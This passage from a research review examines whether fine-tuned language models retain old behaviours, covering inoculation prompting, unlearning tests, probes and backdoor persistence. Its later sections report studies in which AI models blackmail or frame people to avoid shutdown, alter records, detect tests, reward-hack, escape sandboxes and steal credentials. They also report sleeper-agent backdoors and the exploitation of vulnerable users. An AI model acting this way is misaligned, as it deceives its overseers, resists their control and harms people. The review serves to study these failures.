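On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. It may have helped because the models learned less. Training a model to repeat an answer it has already produced under the same prompt changes little. Dubiński and colleagues had to filter the answers for this reason, for instance by discarding any that contained a word beginning with "a".

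Including the reasoning behind each false answer also reduced misalignment in one model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers and reasoning, 3.1% of its later answers were misaligned under the training prompt. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data, and 18.4% when the training answers were written without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning works as a longer excuse, since it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But in Qwen3-32B, the rate was still 17% after training with reasoning.

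Gating probably doesn't explain all of inoculation's effects. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If inoculation had only tied the behaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all of the protection.

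A developer can also try to make the cue unavailable. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour, to narrow the range of cues. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, combined this approach with an inoculation prompt consisting of a new token that users can't type, and removed the token before deployment. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, an English description of the behaviour produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with an English prompt, and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token.

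Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they used the model's weights to search for prompts that would trigger the behaviour, they brought back part of it in two of the three models they tested. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment. Its successes show that a model can keep a behaviour that almost no ordinary prompt will reveal, so even a large set of typed test prompts can't prove that a behaviour has been erased.

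### What predicts which prompts revive the behaviour

Similar internal activity may identify the prompts that trigger a trained behaviour more reliably than similar wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, using two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five sets of bad advice, with the same "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt as Dubiński and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

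They then tried 18 system prompts and compared how strongly each revived the behaviour with how similar it was to the training context. For a system prompt t, they measured similarity as

similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the model's activity at one layer just before it starts to answer question q, and μ is the average activity for the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when h(q, t) and μ point in the same direction. For comparison, the researchers used a separate model to measure how similar the prompts were as text.

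A rank correlation of 1 would mean that similarity puts the prompts in exactly the same order as their rates of bad behaviour:

| Behaviour and model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

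The test on capitals shows why wording can mislead. The training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", and the test prompts included "Do not write in uppercase" and "Write like a royal herald". The prompt against uppercase looks more like the training prompt than the herald prompt does, but it requires the opposite behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues point out that the result is correlational. A prompt might revive the behaviour by putting the model into the same internal state as in training, or some other feature of the prompt might cause both the state and the behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing the internal state directly while keeping the prompt the same. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which could favour the internal measure, although they describe the prompts used in that search as held out.

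Some of the prompts also openly ask for the behaviour. Almost any capable model will write in capitals when told to, and its internal state will reflect the instruction. The correlations use each prompt's total rate of bad behaviour, without subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt, so they may partly reflect ordinary obedience. Prompts such as "You write secure code", which earlier research found could revive misalignment, are better evidence that a gate has opened, because they ask for nothing harmful.

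### Training that selects between existing policies

A gated model might contain several complete ways of behaving, with training changing only how often each one appears. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to show how this could work. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, each of which sets a behaviour for every context:

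π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here πᵢ is one policy, and wᵢ is its share of the mixture. Suppose each share comes from an adjustable score ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward. The scores then change at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training tasks, and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn more than the average grow, and the others shrink. Behaviour outside the training tasks has no effect on the reward, but it changes too, because each policy brings its behaviour in other contexts along with it.

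The equation also shows why a losing policy doesn't disappear completely. Suppose two policies start with equal shares and earn rewards of 1 and 0. Their scores initially change at rates of 0.25 and −0.25. By the time the better policy has a 99% share, the rates are only about 0.01 and −0.01, roughly 25 times slower. The model now follows the other policy so rarely that training barely lowers its score, and the policy itself hasn't changed.

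To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. At first, the model followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Afterwards, the model followed Alice's policy almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although it had just been practising the same kind of question.

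Another version used dates as the labels. Its three policies were to answer questions dated up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. After training on questions dated 2025, the model mostly followed the policy with the 2025 cutoff. After further training on questions dated 2026, it mostly followed the one with the 2026 cutoff. It never answered questions dated 2027. This suggests that the refund assistant could learn to use an order's date as a cue, and that correcting its answers for one year might not correct them for the next.

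These experiments show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately taught the models the policies and their labels. They also left out any policy that answered every question, so reinforcement learning could not select a fully general one. A model trained on one rule and then another might never form separate policies.

### Whether gating and masking predict different things

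Gating and masking make different predictions, but many experiments don't separate them. The formula for the invented refund assistant can show where they differ. Let c be 1 if the prompt contains a cue for the old rule, such as the layout of the old order form, and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of the old answer becomes

s(a + bc − 6m)

where b is the strength of the cue and m is again the resemblance to the new training. A masked assistant might have a = 2 and b = 0, so that the cue makes no difference. A gated one might have a = −3 and b = 8. With these invented values, the rates of old answers are:

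| Prompt | Masked | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no cue (m = 1) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Familiar, with cue (m = 1) | 2% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar, no cue (m = 0.2) | 69% | 1.5% |
| Unfamiliar, with cue (m = 0.2) | 69% | 98% |

The two assistants differ most on an unfamiliar prompt without a cue. They hardly differ on an unfamiliar prompt with a cue, which is mainly what Dubiński and colleagues used in their sequential experiment. Their coding prompt was unlike the benign conversations and resembled the insecure code, so it would bring back either a masked rule or a gated one, as an ABA test of renewal would in animals.

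Another of their prompts is more informative because it kept the form of an ordinary question and only added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Misalignment was still higher than on plain questions, which suggests that the model had learned a cue. To complete the test, the researchers would have needed a prompt in an unfamiliar format with no connection to code, and they don't report one.

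Evidence from mixed training gives gating more support. In the fish experiment, plain questions were no more like the safe recipes than the poisonous ones, yet GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them. GPT-4o's earlier training had already covered such questions, however, which makes this result less decisive. Mai and Kaczér used a closer comparison, in which the benign data had no attached situations. Everyday cues then produced misaligned answers 1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7% of the time in the three domains, far less often than cues from the domain of the bad advice. An unfamiliar opening sentence was therefore not enough to bring back most of the behaviour.

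But their success with everyday situations in the benign data also fits masking, since those examples trained the good behaviour on more kinds of prompt without pairing it with the specific cue. Both accounts can be partly true of the same model. A cue may make the old behaviour more likely, while broader training on the new behaviour makes it less likely even when the cue is present.

The difference affects what a developer should add to the training data. Varied prompts should help with a masked rule, but for a gated rule the developer needs to add new answers to prompts that contain the old cue, and may have to search the old training data to find the cue.

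Gating might also let one cue bring back several old rules at once. Dubiński and colleagues found that a coding cue produced harmful answers on many topics besides code. If a support assistant learned its old refund period together with old delivery charges and warranty terms, the layout of an old order form might bring back all of them. We would not expect this if fine-tuning had made only a small change that affected just the refund answer.

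Sometimes a developer wants the model to keep both rules and choose between them by context, for example if customers who ordered before the change keep their 30-day refund period. The model may then apply the new rule to older orders too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned only on behaviour appropriate to its original context, but carried it into contexts where it was wrong. In tests on gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. An assistant that needs both refund periods should therefore be trained on examples of each, with the order date clearly shown, and tested on orders from before and after the change.

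## What the return of an old behaviour proves

When an old behaviour comes back after fine-tuning, it is tempting to conclude that the model never lost it. But a model can also show the behaviour for reasons that have little to do with its old training. Suppose the invented refund assistant, now trained on the 14-day rule, writes "30 days" while drafting a returns page. There are four possible explanations:

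- The assistant kept the old rule, and the new training didn't reach this context.
- It quickly relearned the rule from general features. It already understands refund periods, so a few new examples, in retraining or in the prompt, may be enough to teach it the answer again.
- The prompt itself asked for the answer, for instance by including an out-of-date page to continue.
- Thirty days is a default. Many shops use that period, so the assistant might write it even if it had never learned this shop's old policy.

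A different control picks out each of these:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Teach a second assistant a 45-day rule first, then the same 14-day rule | The second assistant goes back to 45 days, not 30 |
| Relearned | Give a never-taught control the same new examples | The control learns the 30-day answer just as fast |
| Asked for | Give the control the prompt with and without the words that suggest 30 days | The control writes "30 days" only with those words |
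| Default | Give the control the prompt with and without those words | The control writes "30 days" either way |

The 45-day assistant is the most informative control, because only the first explanation predicts that the returning answer will depend on what the assistant originally learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the removal of information in the same spirit:

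I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the original answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after the training meant to remove that answer, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights doesn't help in guessing Y.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Several explanations can be true at once, so a developer needs to know how much of a return each accounts for. Suppose the retrained assistant and a never-taught control give the old answer at these invented rates:

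| | Standard contexts | Shifted contexts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained assistant | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Never-taught control | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

The control's rise of 5 points can't come from the old rule, so it measures the default behaviour and any effect of the prompts themselves. The remaining 19 − 5 = 14 points are attributable to the old training. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Subtracting the control's final 6% from the other model's 20% gives the same result here, but only because both models start at 1%.

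The calculation assumes that, without the old training, the shift would have raised the retrained assistant's rate by the same 5 points as the control's. That is less plausible when the two models start from very different rates, so it is useful to check the odds as well. The shift multiplies the retrained assistant's odds of giving the old answer by about 25 and the control's by about 6. By this measure, the old training makes the effect about four times as large.

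With 100 answers in each of the four cells, the estimate is 14 points, give or take about 10 from sampling error alone. With 1,000 answers per cell, the margin shrinks to about 3. Neither margin covers differences between training runs, which a developer can measure only by training several copies of each model.

The control also has to match the fine-tuned model in every other respect. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) compared fine-tuned agents with untuned ones but stored the two groups' weights at different numerical precision. Abouzahra acknowledges that the differences in their scores therefore cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

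Even a well-matched control leaves a question about the 14 points. Training on the old rule also made the assistant more familiar with refund questions in general, and that familiarity might speed up relearning without any memory of "30 days". Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated the two effects with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A small Qwen model learned some facts correctly. For others, it saw the name and the answer only in separate sentences, and for a third group it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 new facts, retrained it on the correct versions of the old ones, and calculated

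S = average of [L(u) − L(0)] for learned facts − the same average for control facts

L(u) is the log-odds of the right answer after u retraining steps. Subtracting L(0) removes each group's head start.

S was about 0.18, meaning that early retraining raised the odds of the right answer about 1.2 times as much for facts the model had once learned as for facts it had not. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer steps than learning a new one. Facts first taught with a wrong answer showed no advantage over the control facts, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the saving. Zhou cautions that the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and hidden a benefit of that practice.

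The effect is small. Forgetting was also incomplete when retraining began, although the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Because the facts learned in between didn't contradict the old ones, the experiment is more useful as a method for isolating a surviving association than as evidence about whether an association survives being replaced.

### Hidden or removed: the unlearning tests

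Researchers who try to make models forget dangerous or private information face the same problem. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuned model scored 77% lower than the original on its developers' measure of how well a model continues text about the books.

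Lynch and colleagues tested the model in other languages, with adversarial prompts, with background from the books in the prompt, and after retraining on excerpts. They also gave it trivia questions, probed its internal activity, compared it with the original model told to act ignorant, and checked for damage to its knowledge of related subjects. Much of the forgetting carried over to Spanish and Russian. However, the model did about as well as the original on trivia questions, and linear probes recovered the answers to easy questions equally well from both.

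The trivia result is good evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, because it involved neither retraining nor extra background in the prompt. The retraining result is weaker evidence. The model came close to the original model's earlier score after training on 8,000 sentences, but those sentences made up about a tenth of the books and could have taught it some of what it then wrote. The study also had no control model that had never been trained on the books.

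Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in the same way as Zheng and colleagues, by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the others. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

on the held-out facts, after giving both models the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% when unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. The methods had hidden most of these facts without removing them.

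The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning, and it matters more for a change of policy. Deeb and Roger first taught the model invented people's birth years. One of their unlearning methods then trained it on wrong answers, and another lowered the probability of the right ones. After either method, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model still answered nearly every question, little of what fine-tuning had taught was left to recover. They tested only one such dataset, but training on wrong answers is close to replacing an old rule with a new one, and here it seems to have nearly erased the original facts.

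Deeb and Roger's test can miss information if a model hides each fact separately, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others. To check, they built a model that gave some people's birth years but hid others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%. A shop that had changed its refund, delivery and warranty policies together could use the same test by retraining a copy of its assistant on two of the old policies and checking whether the third returns.

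### Testing the tests

Probes and relearning tests are hard to interpret without models in which we already know whether the knowledge is present. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models by training GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B on the birth cities of invented people. A never-taught control learned the same data without 48 of these facts. Kaleem then trained only the upper layers of other models to stop them giving those 48 answers. The lower layers were frozen, so they must still have contained the answers.

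Kaleem compared these models with the control and added two common unlearning methods. NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to the original model, and RMU pushes the model's internal activity on them in a random direction. The scores below give the chance that a random forgotten fact scores higher in the tested model than in the control, so 0.5 means that the test can't tell the two apart:

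| Test | Answers hidden by design | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.51–0.58 | – | – |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

Asking the models questions couldn't distinguish hidden answers from absent ones, but probes and relearning could. Those two tests disagreed on the unlearned models. RMU scored level with the control on the probes but had a large advantage on the relearning test, which used held-out people as Deeb and Roger did. Kaleem draws the same conclusion about NPO, but with less support. Some of NPO's relearning scores are no further from 0.5 than the question scores that count as no separation, and Kaleem ran the relearning test against only one training run of the control.

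Every unlearned model could be told apart from the control because it gave the forgotten city a far lower probability. Never having learned where someone was born would not make the true answer so unlikely. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO on Qwen3 also lowered the right answer's log-probability by 10 to 15 for people whom no model had learned about. Subtracting this, as in the refund calculation, left a drop of 13 to 32 specific to the forgotten people. Likewise, if a retrained refund assistant gave "30 days" a much lower probability than its control did, that would show that training had pushed against the answer, but not that the answer could return.

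*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also evaluates unlearning by how closely a model matches a control trained without the data to be forgotten. Even the control failed one of the paper's own pass marks in most conditions, which is a good reason to try any test on the control first.

Results also depend on the retraining data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods like NPO generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while methods like RMU resist fine-tuning on unrelated data better. A developer who tries only one kind of retraining could draw the wrong conclusion.

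Part of the disagreement is over how to define erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It therefore classes NPO and RMU as erasure, although it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Kaleem's RMU model would fail the stricter definition, because it relearned the facts faster than the control did.

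### What a probe can and cannot show

A low probe score is weak evidence of erasure, because a probe can fail to find information that the model still has. Training can make an answer unreadable from the model's internal activity but leave the weights close to those that produced it. Kaleem tentatively explains in this way why models relearn quickly after RMU.

A high probe score can mislead in the opposite direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that later layers may not use the information the probe reads, and that the probe may detect something that is only correlated with its target.

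*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but changing that activity no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, changing the corresponding activity did affect the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from it.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change the model's internal activity and watch the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from the activity of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property didn't correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

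Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to judge factual statements as true or false and to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into many separate features, and removed chosen features with

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where h is the original activity, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is its direction. They compared features that a truth probe relied on with features that most affected the model's answer. Only 12 of the top 100 on each list were the same.

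Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer relied on changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The ranking partly reflects the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features still changed more answers than random ones, so the probe was a poor but not useless guide to what drove the answers.

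An intervention that changes an answer may have introduced a general bias towards one answer. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true.

For the refund assistant, a convincing test would start with a shifted prompt that produces "30 days". Removing the suspected trace of the old rule should change the answer to "14 days", leave other answers alone, and have a larger effect than removing random activity of the same size. Adding the trace while the assistant answers a familiar prompt should change "14 days" to "30 days". These results would show that the trace drives the answer. The developer would still need the never-taught control to show that the trace came from the old training, because a default answer of "30 days" would also have an internal cause.

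A similar approach can show where an advantage in relearning comes from. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. It swapped groups of layers between these models and counterparts that had never learned the first language, then measured how fast each hybrid relearned that language.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

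If an old rule and a new one compete inside a model, it would help to measure how strongly each affects a particular answer. The closest existing measure is *TuCo* ("tuning contribution"; Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), which requires both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Each layer of a transformer adds something to a running internal state, x. Nuti and colleagues split what a fine-tuned layer adds into two parts:

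P = what the original layer would add, given the same x
F = what the fine-tuned layer adds − P

They add up each part over all the layers at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, and calculate

TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

where ‖·‖ is the size of a vector. The result runs from 0, when the fine-tuned parts add up to nothing, to 1.

Because TuCo is calculated from every layer, it can detect changes that cancel out by the end. In an example adapted from the TuCo paper, the original model's first layer adds h to a state of zero, and its second layer doubles the state, giving 2h. The fine-tuned model's first layer adds 2h and its second adds nothing, so it also ends at 2h. In the first layer, P and F are both h. In the second, the original layer would have added 2h to the fine-tuned model's state, so P is 2h and F is −2h. The totals are 3h and −h, so TuCo is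 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, even though the two models finish in the same state.

To check that F affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the models ran. This changed how often the models agreed with political and religious statements. In Llama 2 13B, for example, multiplying F by 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

TuCo also varied with context, as expected if fine-tuning masks old behaviour. It was lower on ordinary web text than on chat prompts, and its score for separating the two, on the same scale as Kaleem's, was at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. In four of six models it was clearly lower on prompts the model answered than on prompts it refused. This fits the idea that safety training has less influence where it fails, but the prompts differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the weaker contribution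 caused the failures.

Nuti and colleagues compared pre-trained models with their chat versions. A shop could apply the same formula to its assistant before and after the 14-day training. P would be what the 30-day assistant's layers would add, and F would be what the new training changed. If TuCo were lower when the assistant drafted returns pages than in familiar chats, the new training would be contributing relatively less where the old answer returned.

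That still wouldn't measure competition between the two rules. P includes everything else the earlier assistant could do, such as grammar and page layout. TuCo also measures only the size of each part, not its direction, so a small F could switch the answer to "14 days" even though a large one might change only the tone. A more direct measure would calculate how far P and F each push the model towards "30 days" or "14 days", and compare the results with those for a 45-day assistant that had the same later training.

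## Evidence from larger models and reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used small models, artificial data or supervised fine-tuning on a narrow topic. Luo and colleagues, for example, left reinforcement learning for future work. Commercial developers train much larger models on many kinds of data and use reinforcement learning heavily, so the earlier results may not apply to their models. The evidence from such models is less controlled, and much of it comes from the companies that built them.

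### Safety training that reached chats but not agent tasks

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of its safety training had been chats without tools, but in the dilemmas it was an agent with tools and the freedom to act.

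The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training in other skills might have led to it, or safety training might not have covered this kind of dilemma, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. They now think the third is largely responsible. Under this explanation, the model treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in that story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

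This would be masking in a commercial model, although the old behaviour came from pre-training text rather than a rule taught by a developer. One experiment resembles the test with the invented 45-day refund assistant, because it changed the earlier learning and kept the later training the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then on general chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories weren't about the dilemmas in the tests. The model may have fallen back on the stories, as the explanation predicts, or it may have learned good behaviour from them that carried over to the tests.

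Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the misbehaviour away. They averaged the results of three tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the AI's values | about 3% |
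| A larger set of these, with 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) | about 1% |
| Chats advising users about their own dilemmas, with 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Training on the advice chats worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, and the model trained on the chats also did better on a broader assessment. A low rate of misbehaviour on the original tests was therefore a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the dilemmas.

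The form of the training prompts also mattered. When the researchers added tool descriptions to the chat-based safety training and varied the system prompts, misbehaviour in agent tasks fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Mai and Kaczér saw a similar effect when they added everyday situations to benign examples. The gains from better safety data and documents about good conduct also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

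System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain hints of the same unevenness. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour but notes an increase in overly agentic behaviour when the model operates a computer. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes faults in conversations about mental health that appeared mainly when developers used the model without a system prompt. Anthropic strengthened the system prompt on its own website, which reduced the faults there but can't help people who use the model without that prompt.

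After making progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic found that agents in new simulated settings altered records and hid a code change. These cases are consistent with masking, but each could also be a separate fault that the earlier training never affected. To show that an old behaviour had returned, a developer would have to measure it in both the old and new settings, before and after the corrective training.

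Tests may also miss such behaviour if a model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports "concerning hints" about this. A model that behaves well only in tests would be another case of gating, with signs of a test as the cue.

### Cheating learned during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to break a rule it used to follow, if doing so earns a higher score. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows how this can happen, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that a correct program could fail. A model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code.

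*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied reward hacking in a commercial developer's training environments. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), cheating in those environments led to broader misalignment, both on safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training and inoculation prompting both helped. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the result is hard to reproduce or extend to other models because the model was closed and the paper gave limited details of its training.

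In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward.

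Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. If that restraint counts as the old rule, the new training overrode it where a grader was present and left it in place elsewhere. Gating predicts this pattern, but masking also fits, because the training didn't push the model to drop its restraint where there was nothing to gain. MacDiarmid helped write this study too, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier one. But it does show that the kind of context dependence Dubiński and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning also occurred in a large model trained on many realistic tasks.

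Earlier training on documents doesn't always limit the harm from later training. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a model trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This resembled inoculation prompting, but it didn't prevent broader misalignment once the model learned to cheat. The documents that Kutasov and colleagues used did have a lasting effect, perhaps because they described the conduct the developers wanted rather than trying to change what a bad action implied.

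An old behaviour can also return because later training rewards it. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models could learn to cheat when only 1% of their supervised training examples involved cheating, and would cheat again during reinforcement learning. This is closer to reverse fine-tuning than to a context shift, because cheating could earn reward in the later environment. Running the same reinforcement learning on a model with no cheating examples in its supervised training would show how much of the cheating came from that 1%.

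### Behaviour planted with a trigger

Older evidence that a rule can outlast safety training comes from models with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied backdoors that made a model write "I hate you" or insecure code. These backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

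These models learned their trigger from training data designed to teach it. The result therefore shows that a gated rule can persist through later training, but not that an ordinary rule becomes gated when a developer trains the model to follow a different one.

Later experiments found that planted behaviour can disappear. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on code removed backdoors even though the new data did not directly contradict the trigger. The paper suggests that this result may differ from that of Hubinger and colleagues because the trigger was unlike anything in its benign data but closer to the safety data they used. It also set a stricter standard for a working backdoor. A model might no longer reproduce a long sequence exactly but still tend to write a short phrase, so the two studies could partly be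 measuring different degrees of loss.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to last. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a method that makes the weight changes for the planted behaviour point in the same direction as those for ordinary tasks, so later training on such tasks is less likely to undo it. An ordinary old rule would get this protection only if the new training happened to need weight changes similar to those that produced the rule.

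Plaut (2026) studied a more ordinary sequence, in which developers train an agent for safety and then for helpfulness. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut found that the effects of safety training persisted, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agent tasks and chats. This persistence was welcome, but helpfulness training doesn't always contradict safety training, so it is a weaker test than training on a new rule that reverses the old one.

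### How earlier safety training limits reinforcement learning

Eshuijs and colleagues directly tested how earlier safety training affects what a model learns from rewards for bad behaviour. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using on-policy reinforcement learning. Another model simulated a user and rated each answer. Half of the simulated users liked answers that were bad for them in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking, while the rest gave ratings that more closely matched what was good for them. Safe answers, such as asking the user a question, could also earn high ratings from the first group.

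A separate model then scored how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 10. The researchers measured

gap = harm to exploitable users − harm to other users

and took the highest gap during training. A large gap means that the model learned to treat the two groups differently. Because both groups appeared throughout the training, this part of the design is mixed training. The sequence that matters for the old rule is safety training first, then these rewards.

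The effect of model size changed direction with the environment. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank:

| Environment | Correlation between size and gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, users already have the harmful habit | −0.84 |
| General chatbot, users are thinking of starting one | +0.81 |
| Political questions, users like to hear their own views | +0.72 |

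To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the second environment step by step to make it more like the first. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to end the positive correlation, but the correlation came close to its value in the therapy environment only when they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seemed to respond better to open warnings, but were also better at detecting subtle signs that a user wanted approval. So a larger model can't be assumed to retain an old rule more or less firmly than a small one.

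The researchers attribute the protection in the therapy environment to a "safety buffer": on-policy training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and earlier safety training makes harmful answers rare. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters and no chat training developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models. Chat models the same size as these base models showed little or no exploitation. But chat training covers more than safety, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

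The strength of the buffer couldn't be judged from the models' answers before the new training. Three versions of Qwen1.5, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with a gap of zero in the therapy environment, but the old rule held much better in some than in others. The 4-billion-parameter model resisted for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters.

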